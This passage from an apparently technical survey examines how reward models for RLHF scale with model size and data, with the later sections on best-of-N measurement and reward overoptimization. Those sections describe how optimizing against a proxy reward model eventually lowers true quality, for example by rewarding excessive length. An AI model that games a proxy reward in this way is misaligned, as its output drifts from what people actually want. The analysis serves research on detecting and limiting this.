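|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 comparisons) | 64.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 70.8% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 64.2% | 65.4% | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 68.3% | 69.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |

For the larger model, the benefit of starting from *WorldPM* shrinks from 5.3 points with 7,000 comparisons to 1.3 with 800,000. For the smaller model, it is about a point throughout. *WorldPM* reports relative gains, which look bigger. For example, its 14% gain on one code test is a rise from 60.8% to 69.3%, or 8.6 points. With the RLHFlow data, however, starting from *WorldPM* lowered the larger model's score on one mathematics test from 87.8% to 86.2%, and the model's safety scores showed no consistent gain.

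The columns without forum training also show how much the effect of model size depends on the amount of data. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds only 1.1 points with 7,000 comparisons, but 5.2 points with 800,000. A scaling experiment on only the smallest dataset would have shown little benefit from the larger model. When fine-tuning starts from *WorldPM*, the larger model leads by 5.7 points even with only 7,000 comparisons.

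A checkpoint trained on 5 million forum comparisons already had most of the benefit. Later checkpoints improved further on the objective tests, while the subjective results fluctuated. Wang and colleagues also used a *WorldPM*-based reward model for reinforcement learning at Alibaba. The policy's score on an internal coding benchmark rose from 56.6 to 64.5, but its score on Alpaca Eval hardly changed.

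### A power law for a different task

The smooth power laws of Dou and colleagues come from the policy-matching task mentioned earlier, in which nobody judges quality. In their method, called POLAR, the reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and scores how well the two responses match. Each training example has two responses from one policy, A1 and A2, and a third, B, from another policy. The loss is

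loss = −log sigmoid(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B)),

which is low when the model gives the matching pair the higher score. The validation loss is the same quantity on new examples, and a model could lower it by noticing habits of wording that no reader cares about.

Dou and colleagues trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They fitted

L = 0.9·P^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4·C^(−0.0342),

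where P is the number of parameters and C the training compute. The values of R², the share of variation that a fit accounts for, are 0.989 and 0.991. These are very close fits, but the exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 3%, and over the whole twentyfold range of sizes the fitted loss falls only from about 0.42 to 0.37. With five models and such a narrow range, a straight line against the logarithm of size would fit almost as well.

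To adapt these models to human preferences, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned larger versions on responses that people had ranked. The first fitted law predicts a lower validation loss for 7 billion parameters than for 1.8 billion, but the two sizes performed about equally well on human preference tests. On science and technology questions, for example, they beat the best competing reward model by 26.2 and 24.9 points. Versions that skipped the policy-matching stage remained competitive on these tests, although they did worse as rewards for reinforcement learning. A lower loss on the policy-matching task is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on human comparisons.

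### Scalar and generative reward models

Reward models that output a score, like those so far in this section, are called scalar, and those that write a verdict are called generative. Early in 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argued that the generative kind gains much more from size. Their evidence is average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

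| Reward models | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model at each size | 68.7% (8 billion) | 71.8% (70 billion) |
| RM-NLHF, their own generative model | 64.8% (7 billion) | 73.0% (32 billion) |
| RM-R1, generative | 57.6% (7 billion) | 70.4% (32 billion) |
| The same base models without reward training | 52.1% (7 billion) | 66.7% (32 billion) |

The larger scalar model has nearly nine times the parameters of the smaller one and scores about 3 points higher, while RM-NLHF gains about 8 points from less than five times the parameters. But the scalar comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models come from different developers who used different training data and methods. Better data or methods at 8 billion parameters could hide a benefit from the larger size.

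In the generative rows, the base models improve by almost 15 points between the two sizes with no reward training, more than either trained family gains. RM-NLHF's training adds about 13 points at 7 billion parameters but only 6 at 32 billion. The steep slope therefore comes from the base models, and the 7-billion-parameter one was a poor starting point. In a smaller experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues applied a single training method to this model and to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama version reached 63.6% and the other 55.5%, a gap about as large as RM-NLHF's whole gain from size.

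In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence on the starting model when they trained reasoning reward models from two sets of base models at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. From ordinary instruction-tuned models, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose with size from 73.9% to 77.8% to 81.2%. From models that already had extensive training in reasoning, it rose from 69.2% to 79.6% to 81.5%. The gain from the smallest to the largest model is 7.3 points in the first series and 12.3 in the second, mainly because the second series starts 4.7 points lower at 7 billion parameters.

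Chen and colleagues also point to families of scalar reward models in which the smaller model scores higher. The InternLM2 models are nearly tied, at 73.9% with 7 billion parameters and 73.6% with 20 billion. The Skywork models score 77.5% with 8 billion and 73.8% with 27 billion, but the smaller one starts from a Llama model and the larger from Google's Gemma, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

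Scalar models do improve with size when the data is fixed. Eisenstein's team found this on both of its datasets, and the *WorldPM* fine-tuning runs gained 5.2 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters with 800,000 comparisons. The small gain with 7,000 comparisons suggests that some published scalar models may appear not to scale because they have too little data for their size. *PaTaRM* (2025) similarly argues that scalar models need far more data than generative ones, but it infers this from the weaker results of its own scalar models, which used a small curated dataset, rather than from a learning curve.

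Written reasoning can still raise accuracy at a fixed model size. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data, one to reason before giving its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The reasoning version averaged 81.2%, compared with 77.4% for the answer-only version. The gain was half a point on RewardBench and 7.1 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both versions are generative, so the experiment doesn't show how a scalar model would have done.

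Later evidence doesn't support a simple rule. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow differing preferences. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored 69.97%, and a general-purpose language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to act as a judge, scored 69.77%. The large judge was only 3 points ahead of a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. This comparison again mixes the effects of size and training, but here the difference in training favours the scalar model, because the large model had no special training as a judge.

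*RRC* (2026) compares the two kinds more cleanly, training a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference comparisons. The generative model ranked responses significantly better, but using its scores for reinforcement learning brought only a marginal improvement. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, scalar models led in ranking at 7 to 8 billion parameters. *RRC* tested only one size, so it can't show whether the gap grows with model size.

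Raychev and colleagues tested the widest controlled range of sizes for generative judges alone, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used each judge to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, then compared the policies by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. In their fit across 16 configurations, each doubling of judge size adds 136 Elo points to the policy for judges that only answer, and 116 for judges that reason first. Under the usual Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 69% and 66% of comparisons. Among answer-only judges, the largest gave the best results, but among reasoning judges the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. A generative judge can therefore gain a lot from size without writing out its reasoning. The experiment included no scalar models, so we can't tell from it whether they would gain as much from the same comparisons.

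## What counts as sample size, and how fewer comparisons can suffice

The learning curves so far count data in comparisons. A team can raise that count in several ways, or train for longer on the comparisons it has, and these choices don't improve a reward model equally. "More data" can mean any of five things:

- more prompts, each with its own pair of responses
- more response pairs per prompt (K responses to one prompt give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 8 give 28)
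- more labels per pair, from several people who judge the same two responses
- more epochs, or passes through the same comparisons
- more optimizer steps, the individual updates to the weights

Extra prompts, pairs and labels add new information, while extra epochs and optimizer steps only change how much the model learns from the existing data.

### Prompts against pairs

Suppose that accuracy rises by 1.5 points with each doubling of independent comparisons, starting from 65% at 1,000. Pairs that share a prompt overlap in what they can teach, so they aren't independent. Survey statisticians treat m answers with correlation ρ as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, this invented team would see:

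| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 65.0% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 66.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 69.5% |

Plotting the 1,000-prompt rows against the number of comparisons shows only the effect of adding pairs per prompt, because the number of prompts is fixed. The last doubling of comparisons adds only 0.6 points, while doubling the number of prompts would still add 1.5. The team could therefore wrongly conclude from the plot that more labelling is a waste of money.

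Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, ran this comparison on about 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series they kept all the questions and used 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and used from one eighth of the questions up to all of them. Some datasets in the two series are therefore the same size. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000 solutions. At equal size, the reward model trained on more questions always picked better solutions, and its lead was larger in best-of-64 than in best-of-4. Extra solutions per question also helped, but less than extra questions did.

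This result comes from one task, where the labels marked each solution as right or wrong instead of comparing two. Forty replies to an open-ended request may differ more than forty attempts at one problem, which probably repeat a few approaches and mistakes. So the size of the advantage could easily change with the task.

### Labels, epochs and steps

Relabelling a pair makes its label more reliable, but the same money could buy a label on a new pair. For close pairs, a label with error rate q carries roughly (1 − 2q)² as much information as a perfect one. At q = 0.2, labelling three new pairs once each is worth about 1.1 perfect labels, while labelling one pair three times and taking the majority is worth about 0.6, because the majority is still wrong about 10% of the time. For training, it is therefore better to label new pairs, unless responses are expensive to generate. This conclusion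 does not carry over to test sets, where wrong labels hide real gains.

Whether another epoch helps can depend on the test. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four human labels for every pair. Two epochs gave the best accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons, but three gave a better score on RewardBench 2, mainly in the category that tests whether an answer stays on topic. Gao and colleagues found in an experiment with a gold reward model that extra epochs are not a general substitute for new comparisons.

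The number of optimizer steps can vary widely without affecting the result. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used batches of 256 comparisons in early experiments and 10,240 in their final runs. One epoch of their 26 million training comparisons takes about 102,000 steps with the small batches and 2,500 with the large ones. They saw no change in final performance, and the large batches reduced training compute by about 35%. A learning curve plotted against steps would look very different for the two batch sizes. Curves from checkpoints of a single run, such as those of Bai and colleagues, can't separate the effects of steps and comparisons because both increase together.

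### Four datasets with different curves

Even when teams count sample size the same way, the slope depends on which comparisons they collect. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the slope on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. They trained reward models from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion). Of the datasets, HH-RLHF contains the dialogue comparisons from Bai and colleagues, UltraFeedback has labels from a language model, LMSYS consists of Chatbot Arena votes, and SafeRLHF is about safety.

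On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain per doubling, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. The three early studies had found 1.0 to 1.8 points. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones did. In the *WorldPM* fine-tuning runs, the larger model gained more, but those runs compared different datasets and tested the models on outside questions with correct answers. A large model may still have a lot to learn about correctness even when it has little left to learn about one dataset's typical choices.

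Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. For HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% was enough, while SafeRLHF took at least half. LMSYS is about the same size as SafeRLHF, but accuracy on it levelled off sooner, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the 95% mark is easier to reach on a dataset where final accuracy is low, because guessing already gives 50%. A model that ends at 65% accuracy reaches the mark after 78% of its improvement over guessing, compared with 88% for a model that ends at 85%.

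More data from the same source often failed to improve the RewardBench score, and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores at every sample size, HH-RLHF the best reasoning scores, and SafeRLHF the best safety scores. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF outperformed one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much the full dataset adds over a 10% to 25% sample.

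### Why accuracy survives flipped labels

In a further experiment, the team flipped a random 30% of the training labels. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
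| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Most of the models lost surprisingly little accuracy, but Shen and colleagues' description of the datasets as extremely noise invariant doesn't fit the lowest result, from Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. If Llama 2 reached 70% with clean labels, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at 55%, barely better than chance.

The reason is that random flips shrink score gaps without reversing them. The formula for wrong test labels applies here too. When a share q of the training labels flips, a response that people prefer with probability p appears as preferred with probability q + (1 − 2q)p. With q = 0.3, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a unanimous one becomes 70%. But any p above 50% stays above 50% as long as q is below one half, so a reward model that fits the noisy labels perfectly still puts every pair in the right order. Its score gap for the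 90% pair falls from 2.2 to about 0.7, which makes it less confident, but its accuracy doesn't change because accuracy depends only on the order. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%.

Flipped labels reduce accuracy when data is limited, because a weaker signal is harder to find. Flipping 30% of labels leaves each with 0.4², or 16%, of its information by the earlier rule of thumb, which is like discarding five sixths of the dataset. This fits the saturation results reasonably well, so the robustness to noise and the flat learning curve are largely the same finding. HH-RLHF models needed only 10% to 25% of their data to come within 5% of full accuracy, and three of the four lost only about 7% to 11% when labels were flipped.

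Flipping labels also lowered calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For the Llama 2 chat model trained on UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on RewardBench. This improvement isn't worth having, because a reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random.

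More data averages out random label flips, but not errors that labellers share, such as a bias towards length.

### Reading a saving off a learning curve

A method is more data-efficient than a baseline if it reaches the same performance with fewer comparisons. If the baseline needs n₀ comparisons to reach a given accuracy and the new method needs n₁, the saving is 1 − n₁/n₀. When learning curves are plotted with the number of comparisons on a logarithmic axis, a method that always needs the same fraction of the baseline's comparisons has the same curve shifted left by a constant distance. If the two curves converge instead, the saving shrinks as the dataset grows, so a figure measured at 5,000 comparisons may not apply at 500,000.

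Papers often report only the gain in accuracy at a fixed amount of data. If the baseline's accuracy rises by s points per doubling of data, a gain of g points is equivalent to multiplying the data by 2^(g/s). A 1-point gain is therefore equivalent to 1.9 times the data when the baseline rises by 1.1 points per doubling, but 4 times when it rises by 0.5. Modest improvements look like large savings in data wherever the baseline curve is nearly flat.

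Small savings are hard to measure for the same reason. At 1.1 points per doubling, a 30% saving in comparisons corresponds to a difference of less than 0.6 points, which is about how much two training runs with different seeds typically differ.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Shen and colleagues tried to get more from each label by training only on pairs whose responses were dissimilar according to a small embedding model. Accuracy often improved for the 350-million-parameter model, but with 1 billion parameters or more there was little difference from a random sample of the same size. Testing only the small model would therefore have overstated the method's benefit for larger ones.

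Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, build each comparison by sampling N responses to a prompt, finding the best, and pairing it with a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. In their experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered UltraFeedback prompts, and an existing reward model chose the best response. With N = 16, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. That is 75% fewer comparisons, but it required generating 32,768 responses instead of 16,384.

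The explanation comes from a related paper by the same team, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which shows that the speed of learning depends on the margin and connectivity of the comparisons. Margin is the size of the score gaps that the model has to learn. A wider gap allows more estimation error before the order reverses. Connectivity is how well the comparisons link all the responses that matter at test time.

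Raising N improves margin and damages connectivity. In a simplified version where the rejected response is a fresh random draw, the score gap between responses y and y′ grows as

N · log(F(y) / F(y′)),

where F is the share of sampled responses that are no better than the one in question. Take responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.69, so this term is 1.4 at N = 2 and 11.1 at N = 16. At the same time, the winner is nearly always an excellent response, and the data contains few comparisons between two mediocre ones. On synthetic data this eventually made a large N worse: with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10%. On the UltraFeedback prompts, N = 2 caught up but didn't overtake.

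Using fewer comparisons can require more human judgement. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that a labeller can find the best of N responses with about log₂ N pairwise choices in a tournament, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses has 4 rounds and 15 matches, so 2,048 comparisons of 16 responses would take 30,720 human choices, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairwise comparisons they replace. Even a labeller who reads each response only once has to read twice as many in total. The method is worthwhile when choosing the best of 16 takes little more effort than choosing between two, as it might with images, or when an automatic judge makes the choices.

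In all the experiments on real text, the team trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. They repeated the experiments with three other models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and saw the same broad pattern, with more variation at small sample sizes. This shows that the pattern is somewhat robust to the choice of model, but it shows very little about the effect of model size.

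### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection starts from a pool of unlabelled pairs and decides which to send to a labeller next. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose the pair with the largest value of

D − |estimated score gap|,

where D is the half-width of the confidence interval around the gap. Consider a pair with an estimated gap of 2.0 ± 1.5. The interval is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the model already knows which response is better. A pair at 0.1 ± 0.6 has a much narrower interval that includes zero, and a label there is more useful. Methods that simply target the widest interval would pick the wrong pair.

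In theory, the new rule can need far fewer labels. In an example with d unrelated directions to learn, one of which has a small gap ε, a widest-interval method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The advantage is smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun tested the rule on the Anthropic helpful and harmless comparisons, training a linear layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the rule was consistently more accurate than random selection and four other methods. It also did best when the reward models picked the best of 8 responses, though some of the confidence intervals included zero improvement. Zhao and Jun don't report what percentage of labels the rule saves.

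The method needs fewer labels but more coordination. It requires generating the whole pool in advance and refitting the model after each batch while labellers wait. People also disagree most on pairs with small gaps, so the labels for those pairs are noisier. Only one small, frozen model was tested, so it is unclear whether pairs chosen for one reward model would be as useful for training another.

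Active selection picks near-ties, whereas best-versus-random sampling avoids them. The two may suit different stages. Easy pairs quickly teach the model the broad direction of the preference, which would explain why a large N helped most when there were few comparisons. Close pairs become more useful once the model has learned that direction.

### Using the strength of a preference

An ordinary label gives the direction of a preference and not its strength. Kaufmann and colleagues sort comparisons into small groups, rank each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, and train the model to reproduce the ranking. For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is stronger, the model maximises

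[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, so the product is high only if both gaps are positive and s₁ is the larger gap. For a group with one comparison, the expression reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

On MultiPref, the measure of preference strength was how far the four labellers agreed. Over 30 seeds, using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points compared with ordinary training, and it matched ordinary training's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Cheaper signals did worse. The labellers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times had worked well in simulations but did not help here, possibly because the labellers were also filling in other fields.

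A team that already collects four labels per pair gets the 30% saving without buying more labels. A team that collects one label per pair would have to buy 2,800 labels instead of 1,000 to replace 1,000 pairs with 700, although the extra votes would also make the labels more accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues varied the amount of data but don't report how the saving changes with model size.

### Curating what already exists

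Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after checking. In the first stage, people verified a small set under a strict protocol. Language models were then shown these examples and labelled similar pairs, focusing on the kinds the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the rest automatically.

In an early version with 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the reward model the team started with, while adding checked ones kept raising the average benchmark score. The flipping experiments suggest that such a large addition should still have helped if its errors had been random. These public comparisons more likely contained the same errors as each other, or repeated what the model had already learned.

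An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8% of this mixture, about 290,000 comparisons, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This doesn't show that a reward model can be built with 98% less data, because the earlier model had different training data and a different starting point, and someone first had to process the 16 million comparisons to find the good ones.

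Curation takes careful human work, so a developer needs fewer labels but pays much more for each. In a controlled test on one round of curation, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. With a description of what the user wanted, they raised it to 72.1, and when they also had search engines and other tools, they raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 in a separate test. The final dataset produced strong reward models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, though this doesn't measure how much curation reduces the data needed at each size.

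### Comparisons from web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use no labellers in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and train the reward model to score each opening's true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the batch. A batch of B passages yields B(B − 1) comparisons, so a larger batch creates more comparisons from the same text.

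With 11 million tokens of text and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best RewardBench 2 score during training was 1.0 point above the starting score for batches of 8, and 7.7 points above it for batches of 32. Where the passages were cut mattered as well as the number of comparisons. When the team cut only at the ends of sentences, the gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. The team attributes this to easier comparisons, because its method for cutting at sentence ends filled each batch with unrelated passages. With cuts anywhere, many of the wrong continuations came from the same document as the right one.

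The labels are free, but the model has to score every opening with every continuation, so with batches of 32 it processes each passage about 32 times. The gains also start from a low base. The 3-billion-parameter model ended at 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while a model of the same size from Liu and colleagues scores 74.7.

The method improved reward models at every size tested, from 1 to 7 billion parameters, in two model families. This is better evidence on scale than there is for the other methods. Its effect on a policy is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning with the trained 7-billion-parameter reward model raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 26.8% to 42.0%. But using the same reward model before any web training, with a random scoring layer, raised accuracy to 39.9% from the same starting point.

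Fan and colleagues don't estimate how many human comparisons the web text replaces. To do so, they would need to fine-tune on human comparisons with and without the web training, and measure the horizontal distance between the two learning curves. That distance may depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, because the advantage of starting from the largest forum-trained *WorldPM* model shrank as the fine-tuning data grew.

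## Measuring best-of-N performance against a gold reward model

The learning curves so far mostly measure how well reward models judge pairs that researchers chose in advance. In best-of-N, the reward model has to find the best of many responses, and one confident mistake can spoil the result. Measuring the quality of the chosen responses with a gold reward model takes five steps:

1. Sample a pool of N responses to each test prompt from the policy.
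2. Score every response with both the proxy reward model and the gold reward model.
3. For each n from 1 to N, estimate the average gold score of the response that the proxy would pick from n samples.
4. Average these estimates over all the prompts.
5. Plot the result against n, or against the KL divergence that corresponds to n.

In this section, N is the size of the pool and n is the number of responses that the proxy chooses among.

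### One pool for every n

The third step can be done directly by drawing n fresh responses, recording the gold score of the one the proxy picks, and repeating. For a single prompt, a hundred repetitions of best-of-1,000 would take 100,000 responses, and best-of-500 would take another 50,000. *WebGPT* introduced an estimator that uses the same pool of responses for every value of n.

Sort the pool by proxy score, with the lowest first, and let g_i be the gold score of the response in position i. Now imagine drawing n of the N responses at random. There are C(N, n) possible subsets, all equally likely. The proxy picks response i only if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets. The average gold score of the pick is therefore

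estimate(n) = sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · g_i.

The weights add up to 1 because each subset has exactly one highest-scoring member. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that this proves the hockey-stick identity for binomial coefficients. The estimator is unbiased because a random subset of independent samples has the same distribution as a fresh draw of the same size.

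Suppose a pool has four responses whose gold scores, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, are 0, 1, 3 and 2. The proxy ranks the best two responses in the wrong order.

| n | Weights on gold scores 0, 1, 3, 2 | Average gold score of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 |

The gold score rises and then falls, although the proxy orders five of the six pairs correctly. If the proxy had swapped the worst two responses instead, it would still have five pairs right, but the gold score would rise all the way to 3. Mistakes near the top of the proxy's ranking matter more as n grows.

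The estimate is least precise at the right end of the curve, because the proxy's top response has a weight of n/N, which grows with n. In a large pool, the estimate at n = N/10 is about as precise as an average of 19 responses, and at n = N it is the gold score of a single response. Aouad and colleagues test 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each and let n go up to 8,192, so the last point on each curve is an average of 128 gold scores, one per prompt. Neighbouring points also depend on nearly the same responses, so a smooth curve may still be imprecise.

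### Converting n to KL divergence

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive this formula by replacing each response with its percentile u in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1. For a single sample, every percentile is equally likely, so the density is 1. For the best of n samples, the density is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n samples is −1/n, so the average log ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

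For n = 1,000 the result is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or 10.0 nats. Using 60 times as many samples therefore adds only about 4 nats.

The formula is exact only under the conditions set out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024): no two responses may have the same score, the set of possible responses must be infinite, and the distribution of scores must be continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has a finite set of possible responses, so in practice the formula is an upper bound.

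The true KL divergence can be much lower than the formula's value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the example of a policy with two equally likely responses. As n grows, best-of-N returns the better one almost every time, so its probability rises from 0.5 to nearly 1. The KL divergence therefore approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

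This error is small when every response is very unlikely. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 0.002 nats. Long answers usually have probabilities far below 10⁻⁹, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high at about 20 samples.

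The error doesn't affect comparisons between reward models at the same n, because the formula depends only on n, so it only relabels the axis. The error matters when researchers compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, whose KL divergence they have to estimate from the trained policy. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves make best-of-N look worse than it is in such comparisons, because it achieves the same gain with less KL divergence than the axis shows.

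Researchers usually plot the gold score against the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh proves that no method of selection or training can raise a reward's average by more than √(2σ²·KL) if the reward's tails under the original policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². For best-of-1,000 with σ = 1, the limit is 3.4. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.2, so best-of-N with a perfect reward model would come close to the limit, and its curve would be nearly straight on this axis.

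### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used this method in the founding study of overoptimization. Their policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations written for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model came from the same project. They trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled and kept another 10,000 for validation. They also shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that responses from the original policy had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

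With d = √KL, the gold score under best-of-N was close to

R = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α is the slope at the start, and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. The slope at any point is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β,

where the gold score reaches its maximum of α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but this is the position of the peak.) Beyond the peak the gold score declines, and at d = α/β, or four times the KL divergence of the peak, the chosen responses are no better than a random sample.

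For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. Halving β doubles the maximum gold score but moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Nobody would see overoptimization from best-of-N with a reward model that good, although reinforcement learning could still overoptimize against it.

As the proxy grows, α rises and β falls, both roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. A larger reward model therefore gives a steeper initial gain, a later peak and a higher maximum. The team could use these trends to predict the maximum gold score for each model size. The proxy's own score was harder to model. It grew roughly linearly with d, but a straight line fitted poorly, and extrapolations to high KL divergence were too low.

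### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Then the expected gold score of a response is

proxy score × V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of the gold score and W is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3. The gain is smaller than the proxy score suggests, but selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues call this loss regressional and associate it with α, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score.

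For the gold score to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the proxy's errors must get worse among the responses it ranks highest. Gao and colleagues think the second is the main cause and link it to β. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length. Best-of-N then selects answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps. On this account, β falls with model size because larger reward models score unfamiliar responses more reliably.

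The decline appears in averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look very different. This table shows some of the picks for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| n | Chosen response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
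| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer at n = 10 but a different one at larger n. The gold reward model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge, an error the experiment can't detect.

### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they couldn't have adjusted the formula to suit the new points.

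However, going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. Other smooth curves with two fitted coefficients might have predicted the results over that range about as well. The prediction was also for further optimization against reward models that the team had already trained, so it doesn't test whether α and β can be predicted for a much larger reward model or dataset.

### More comparisons and more epochs

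For best-of-N, the team also trained proxies for every combination of model size and dataset size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of all sizes had a validation loss close to that of guessing, and using them to choose the best of 1,000 responses gained little. Above that, every model improved with more data, larger ones generally faster.

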